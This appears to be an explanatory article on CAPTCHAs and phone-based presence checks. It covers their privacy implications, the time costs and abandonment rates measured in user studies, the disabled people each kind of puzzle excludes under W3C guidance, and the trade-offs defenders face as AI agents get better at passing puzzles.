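Google requires its own background software on Android phones but not on iPhones, and Xataka takes this as proof that Google's motive is control rather than security. That doesn't quite follow, because Apple has its own attestation system, which Google may be relying on. GrapheneOS argues more convincingly that its system is more secure than the phones Google accepts. If so, the check tests for certification rather than security, and a customer with a well-protected phone could fail while one with an old certified phone passes.

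Kushnir argues that every successful scan reveals to Google which device visited which website and when, and that a stable hardware identity would follow the user across browsers and private windows. He infers this from the design and hasn't shown that Google keeps such a record. The concern is still reasonable, since Google's App Store listing for its reCAPTCHA app includes location and identifiers among the data the app may collect and link to a user's identity.

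Part of Google's answer is legal. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* reports that in 2026 Google changed reCAPTCHA's role from data controller to data processor. The websites that use it now decide how their visitors' personal data is used, and Google handles the data for them. This restricts what Google may do with the data, but Google's servers can still receive it.

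Separating the check on the phone from the visit to the website would ease the conflict between counting phones and tracking them. Existing anonymous-token schemes can do this with a blind signature. The user's software disguises a token before an issuer signs it, then removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the issuer can't connect it to the earlier request. The issuer can therefore limit how many tokens each phone receives without learning where the user uses them.

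Google's browser team has joined Cloudflare, Mozilla, Microsoft Edge and Shopify in proposing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, which Techzine describes as a way to recognise people and legitimate bots without invasive tracking. But a token earned yesterday wouldn't prove that a person is present today, so PACT may work better for letting visitors through than for bringing a customer back to make a decision.

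Xataka points out that fake QR codes leading to fraudulent websites became common when restaurants replaced printed menus with QR codes during the pandemic. Its reporter's first reaction to Google's code was to check the address in case it was a scam. Many visitors won't be that careful, especially if scanning a code becomes a normal way to open a website. Kushnir quotes a security professional who doubts that ordinary office workers could learn to tell a real verification code from a malicious one. Google doesn't seem to have answered this objection publicly. Passkeys largely avoid the problem because the browser checks the website's address for the user.

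In 2023 Google proposed **Web Environment Integrity**, which would have let a website ask a visitor's device for a signed statement that the browser was running in an approved environment. The website would then decide how to treat the visitor. Critics including Mozilla and EFF feared that device makers would gain control over access to the web, and Google abandoned the proposal the same year.

Doctorow and Kushnir both see the QR challenge as a return of that idea. They are right that both designs let a website treat people differently depending on whether they can verify themselves with an approved device. But the 2023 proposal would have checked the device doing the browsing and could have worked silently on every visit. The QR code appears only when a rule triggers it, asks for a visible action and can use a separate phone, so someone on a Linux laptop with an unusual browser may pass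 if they have an ordinary iPhone. These differences would matter much less if websites asked for the phone on every visit and stopped offering the picture puzzle.

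## What do these challenges cost the people who must pass them?

Most people lose roughly 2 to 30 seconds on a challenge. People who give up, fail, or can't take the test because of a disability lose more. In the worked example of the shop, a challenge was assumed to drive away 5% of legitimate sessions, but the real share may be higher.

### Seconds, errors and lost customers

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) compared common puzzles by paying 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while the rest thought they were testing account-creation forms and were shown a CAPTCHA each time they pressed "submit". A second study with the same two set-ups counted how many of 574 people quit before the end.

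| Puzzle | Average time | People's accuracy | People who left at it, by version |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 (two settings) | 3–5 seconds for the checkbox, 15–26 with images | 81–82% on images | 11 and 12 |
| Distorted text (three versions) | 9–15 seconds | 73–93% | 9, 13 and 16 |
| hCaptcha images (two settings) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14 and 14 |
| Arkose Labs games (two versions) | 18–42 seconds | Not available | 17 and 22 |
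| Geetest slider | 28–30 seconds | Not available | 46 |

(The accuracy for distorted text is the share of images on which at least two of three people agreed, ignoring capital letters.)

Searles and colleagues left the slowest 5% of attempts at each puzzle out of these times because some people had probably switched to another task, but this may also have removed people who were struggling.

People took 27% longer on average to solve puzzles that interrupted a form than puzzles they had signed up to solve. A shop's customers are interrupted by the puzzle, while people testing a new puzzle have usually signed up to solve it.

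Over ten puzzles, 174 of the 574 people (30%) left, but a shop usually shows only one. At the first CAPTCHA, 53 of the 320 people filling in account forms left (about 17%), compared with 13 of the 254 who had come to solve CAPTCHAs (5%).

The CAPTCHA wasn't the only reason people left. Doubling the pay cut the losses among form-fillers from 45% to 28%, and the study had no comparison group that filled in forms without a CAPTCHA. A customer who wants the shoes may be more patient than a worker earning 75 cents, or may go to another shop. If the shop in the worked example lost 17% of its legitimate sessions instead of 5%, blocking would become cheaper once agents passed 49% of the time, rather than 57%.

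More than twice as many people quit at the slider as at any other puzzle, yet people in the main study rated it among the most enjoyable. Only people who finished all ten puzzles gave ratings, so the ratings exclude anyone who disliked the slider enough to quit.

A larger study found a much lighter burden. For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added reCAPTCHA v2 to a live account service at the University of California, Irvine, for 13 months. The 3,625 people who used it didn't know about the study until afterwards. On average, the checkbox took 1.85 seconds and sessions with image puzzles took 10.3 seconds. People solved 93% of the image puzzles. Most of those who failed one passed on another try, since only 19 of about 1,900 sessions with image puzzles ended in failure.

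Few websites are likely to get better results than these, because about 82% of the university's students are between 18 and 24, and many needed the account for a course. The researchers also call the sample optimistic.

Researchers at UC Irvine estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2. The estimate is rough because it assumes about 100 million sessions a day since 2010, at nearly six seconds each, while the average session in their own study took 3.5 seconds. Even if the total is right, it consists mostly of short delays, which matter far less to a customer than being unable to get in at all.

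### Why a few willing testers can miss the failures

The human scores for new puzzles come from much smaller groups, such as 23 people for IllusionCAPTCHA and three for TuringSpace. Having each person solve many puzzles doesn't make up for this, because scores vary from person to person. Liu and colleagues report that the eight people without a computing background who tried Next-Gen CAPTCHAs scored from 67% to 93%, and that the only participant over 60 scored lowest.

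One person can't show how older customers would do in general, but in the Mechanical Turk study, Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age. At that rate, a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. However, only 58 of the 1,400 participants across both studies were 60 or older.

Suppose 5% of a site's visitors can't solve a puzzle. A random group of eight testers would have a 66% chance of including none of them, and a group of 23 would have a 31% chance. Real groups probably miss them more often, because people who can't see are unlikely to volunteer to test picture puzzles.

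The score also excludes people who leave. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five of 100 visitors can't do the puzzle and ten give up. If the other 85 pass at the 98.8% rate of Next-Gen's first group of testers, only 84 get through, so the failure rate among all visitors is 16% instead of 1.2%. Free retries would help some of the 85, but not the five who can't do the puzzle.

Testers with good equipment can also overlook practical problems. One of the animated Next-Gen puzzles requires an average download of 9.2 megabytes, so a customer with a connection of five megabits per second waits about 15 seconds before the puzzle starts.

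### Whom each kind of puzzle excludes

W3C, the organisation that publishes the main technical standards for the web, has a working group that studies this problem. Its draft, W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), doesn't have W3C's formal endorsement, but it covers the problem in detail:

| Test | People it tends to exclude |
|---|---|
| Distorted text | Blind and partially sighted people, people with dyslexia, and people who don't read the script |
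| Audio | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, people with auditory processing disorders, and anyone in a noisy place |
| Logic or arithmetic | People with learning, language or cognitive disabilities, including dyscalculia |
| Choosing or comparing pictures | Blind people and people with visual processing disorders |
| Sliders and games | People whose device or way of entering input the puzzle doesn't support |
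| Fingerprints | People without fingers, and some older people whose prints sensors can't read |

Someone who is both deaf and blind may be unable to use either the picture or the audio version of a challenge. A phone requirement excludes people without an accepted device.

Blind people often use screen readers, which read web pages aloud. Websites normally give each image a written description for the screen reader, but describing a CAPTCHA's image would give away the answer. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) therefore exempt CAPTCHAs from the full description if the site provides text that identifies the image as a CAPTCHA and offers another version that uses a different sense. The other version is usually audio.

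### Why audio can be the easier route for a machine

An audio CAPTCHA typically asks the visitor to type a few spoken words or digits, and software already transcribes speech well. W3C cites a University of Maryland study in which Google's speech recognition solved Google's audio CAPTCHA 90% of the time. Adding noise makes the challenge harder for both software and people. In an early test of Hotmail's version, none of the four listeners, all of whom had good hearing, could understand it.

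In two older studies that Searles and colleagues summarise, people solved 31% of audio puzzles in one and around 40% in the other. The figures for people and software come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. If they applied to the same test, passing it would more than halve the odds that a visitor is human.

Blind customers have to use the audio version, but an attacker can choose whichever version is easier, as with the picture option beside Google's QR code. Making the pictures harder therefore won't help if the audio stays easy.

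Google has sometimes dealt with this by withholding the audio test. According to W3C, some people who asked for it got a message that their computer or network might be sending automated queries. This keeps machines from taking the easier test, but it also leaves blind people who get the message with no test they can take.

### What the standard permits

WCAG 2.2 added a stricter rule for logging in, which W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains. No step of a login may require a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password, copying out a code or solving a puzzle, unless the site does one of the following:

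- It offers another way to log in that involves no such test.
- It provides a mechanism that helps with the test, such as letting a password manager fill in the password.
- It limits the test to recognising objects.
- It limits the test to recognising pictures or other non-text content that the user supplied earlier.

A site may therefore ask visitors to pick out the cars in a grid of photographs, but it may not rely on puzzles that involve turning a model walrus to face the right way, adding 108 and 52, or multiplying the number of cats by the number of dogs. An audio version doesn't make these puzzles acceptable if visitors have to type out what they hear. The rule also applies to a CAPTCHA that appears only sometimes, such as after several wrong passwords.

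The standard permits simple recognition puzzles, but current agents solve these very well, as their perfect scores on Select Animal showed. Counting, rotation and spatial reasoning puzzles have generally held up better, but a site that uses them at login must also offer an alternative without a puzzle. The next level of the standard, AAA, removes even the exception for recognising objects, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*.

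The login rule doesn't cover creating an account or entering an online shop, where only the general conditions for CAPTCHAs apply. A shop could therefore follow the standard and still turn away someone who can solve neither the picture puzzle nor the audio one.

Scanning a QR code with a phone or confirming a login with a fingerprint doesn't count as a cognitive function test. Presence checks can therefore meet the standard more easily than hard puzzles can, although W3C advises sites to offer a choice of methods.

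### When the agent is how someone uses the web

Handing a challenge to the user works only if the user can do what the AI agent can't or won't do. A blind customer might shop for shoes through an agent that describes them, fills the cart and then reaches a picture puzzle. The agent's developer has told it to stop at CAPTCHAs, so it hands control to the customer, who can't see the picture.

Someone who can barely move their hands may direct an agent by voice. They can read the cart, check the price and decide whether to buy, but they can't drag a jigsaw piece. The puzzle stops them even though they are present and have made the decision the shop wanted from them.

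W3C defines assistive technology as hardware or software that meets needs of disabled users which mainstream products don't. An agent that reads and clicks for someone who can't seems to fit that description. W3C adds that assistive technologies serve narrowly defined groups, whereas ChatGPT's agent is for everybody, but it also says the distinction between assistive and mainstream products isn't absolute. The classification shouldn't be decisive, because a challenge that blocks the agent locks out the customer who relies on it either way.

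The shop can't tell this customer's agent from a scalper's. If it exempts anyone who claims a disability, scalpers will claim one. If it demands proof, disabled people have to reveal private information that other customers don't. W3C reports that disabled people and the organisations that serve them usually oppose special registration strongly because of the stigma and loss of privacy.

The developer could instead let the agent attempt CAPTCHAs for users who say they need it. This would restore access for many of them, but the developer can't check whether they do need it either, and the website would treat the agent's pass as evidence that the visitor is human.

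A better answer is to offer every customer a route without a puzzle, so that nobody has to explain why they need one. A passkey is a good candidate because people can choose a device and an unlocking method that suit them. For a purchase, the shop could also show the order as plain text that a screen reader can read, then ask the customer to approve it.

Some people would still need help, including anyone who can't operate the second device. For them, an advance mandate with a spending limit might work better than a check at every purchase.

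### The squeeze on difficulty

Making a puzzle harder usually lowers the pass rates of people and agents together. When a harder version changes the human pass rate from h to h′ and the agent pass rate from a to a′, the odds factor, h ÷ a, improves only if

a′ ÷ a < h′ ÷ h

The agents' rate has to fall by a larger proportion than the people's rate. In this example with invented numbers, a shop has an easy and a hard version of a puzzle and meets two generations of agent:

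| Version | People | Older agent | Factor | Newer agent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 90% | 1.06 |
| Hard | 80% | 10% | 8 | 85% | 0.94 |

People's pass rate on the hard version is 84% of their rate on the easier one. For the older agent the figure is only 20%, so the hard version separates it from people much better. For the newer agent it is 94%, so a pass on the hard version is slight evidence of a machine, and the shop turns away another 15 people in every 100 without getting any better at telling people from that agent.

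The costs follow the same pattern. In the earlier shop example, with 200 legitimate and 800 abusive sessions, we can ignore friction and assume that the shop loses a sale whenever a customer fails. Switching to the hard version then cuts the total cost from $850 to $360 against the older agent, but raises it from $1,490 to $1,560 against the newer one. Blocking everyone would cost $1,000, which is less than using either version against the newer agent.

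A challenge with a better factor can still cost the shop more. If the shop had only 20 abusive sessions, all from the older agent, the easy version would cost it $70 and the hard version $204, mostly in lost customers.

In Searles and colleagues' Mechanical Turk study, people's accuracy on hCaptcha fell from 81.4% on the easy setting to 70.6% on the difficult one, which is about 87% of their easy-setting accuracy. If an agent passed the easy setting 50% of the time, it would have to pass the difficult one less than about 43% of the time for the change to raise the ratio of human to agent pass rates. The study didn't test agents on either setting, and HLL tested harder versions only on agents. To tell whether a harder version helps, a site needs pass rates for both people and agents on the same puzzles.

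People solved reCAPTCHA's images about as accurately on the stricter setting as on the easy one, but Google let fewer people through with just a click (71% compared with 85%). A site that picks "most secure" may therefore interrupt more customers without giving them harder puzzles.

### What defenders can do about it

The most common reply is to challenge only suspicious sessions. This reduces the total burden, since about 80% of sessions at Irvine needed only the checkbox, but it can concentrate the remaining burden on certain people. Searles and colleagues estimate that first-year students got an image puzzle in 38% of their sessions and final-year students in 13%. They inferred this from how long each session took, so slower clicking could explain part of the gap. Newer students may also have had less browsing history for Google to judge.

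This could be serious for disabled users. Many people who use assistive technology navigate by keyboard, and W3C describes reports that keyboard navigation triggers reCAPTCHA v2's picture puzzle. Blocking cookies or browsing privately can also trigger it. W3C's own trials on Google's test page mostly went well, so the puzzle doesn't appear every time. A shop that relies on risk scores should still check whether keyboard-only visitors get more puzzles than others.

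W3C suggests that someone who can't solve one puzzle should be able to request a different kind, but every extra kind gives an attacker another option. Alternatives without a puzzle avoid some of this problem. For example, a site can limit what new accounts may do, which makes each one less useful to an abuser and gives customers nothing to solve. The New Zealand Government advises its web teams to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible and use other methods against bots.

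Some alternatives that worked on simple scripts won't stop an AI agent. Hilton's loyalty programme added a decoy field to its sign-in page, labelled "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank." The label is for people whose screen readers find the field, but an agent can read it too.

The third reply is to adapt the difficulty, which Liu and colleagues say real deployments should consider. A site could start with an easy puzzle and save the harder ones for sessions that look riskier. It could also choose puzzles with smaller downloads for visitors on slow connections.

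A system that treats a wrong answer as a sign of risk would give a harder picture to a customer who failed because they couldn't see the first one. After a second failure, it would be better to offer the customer a passkey or help from a member of staff.
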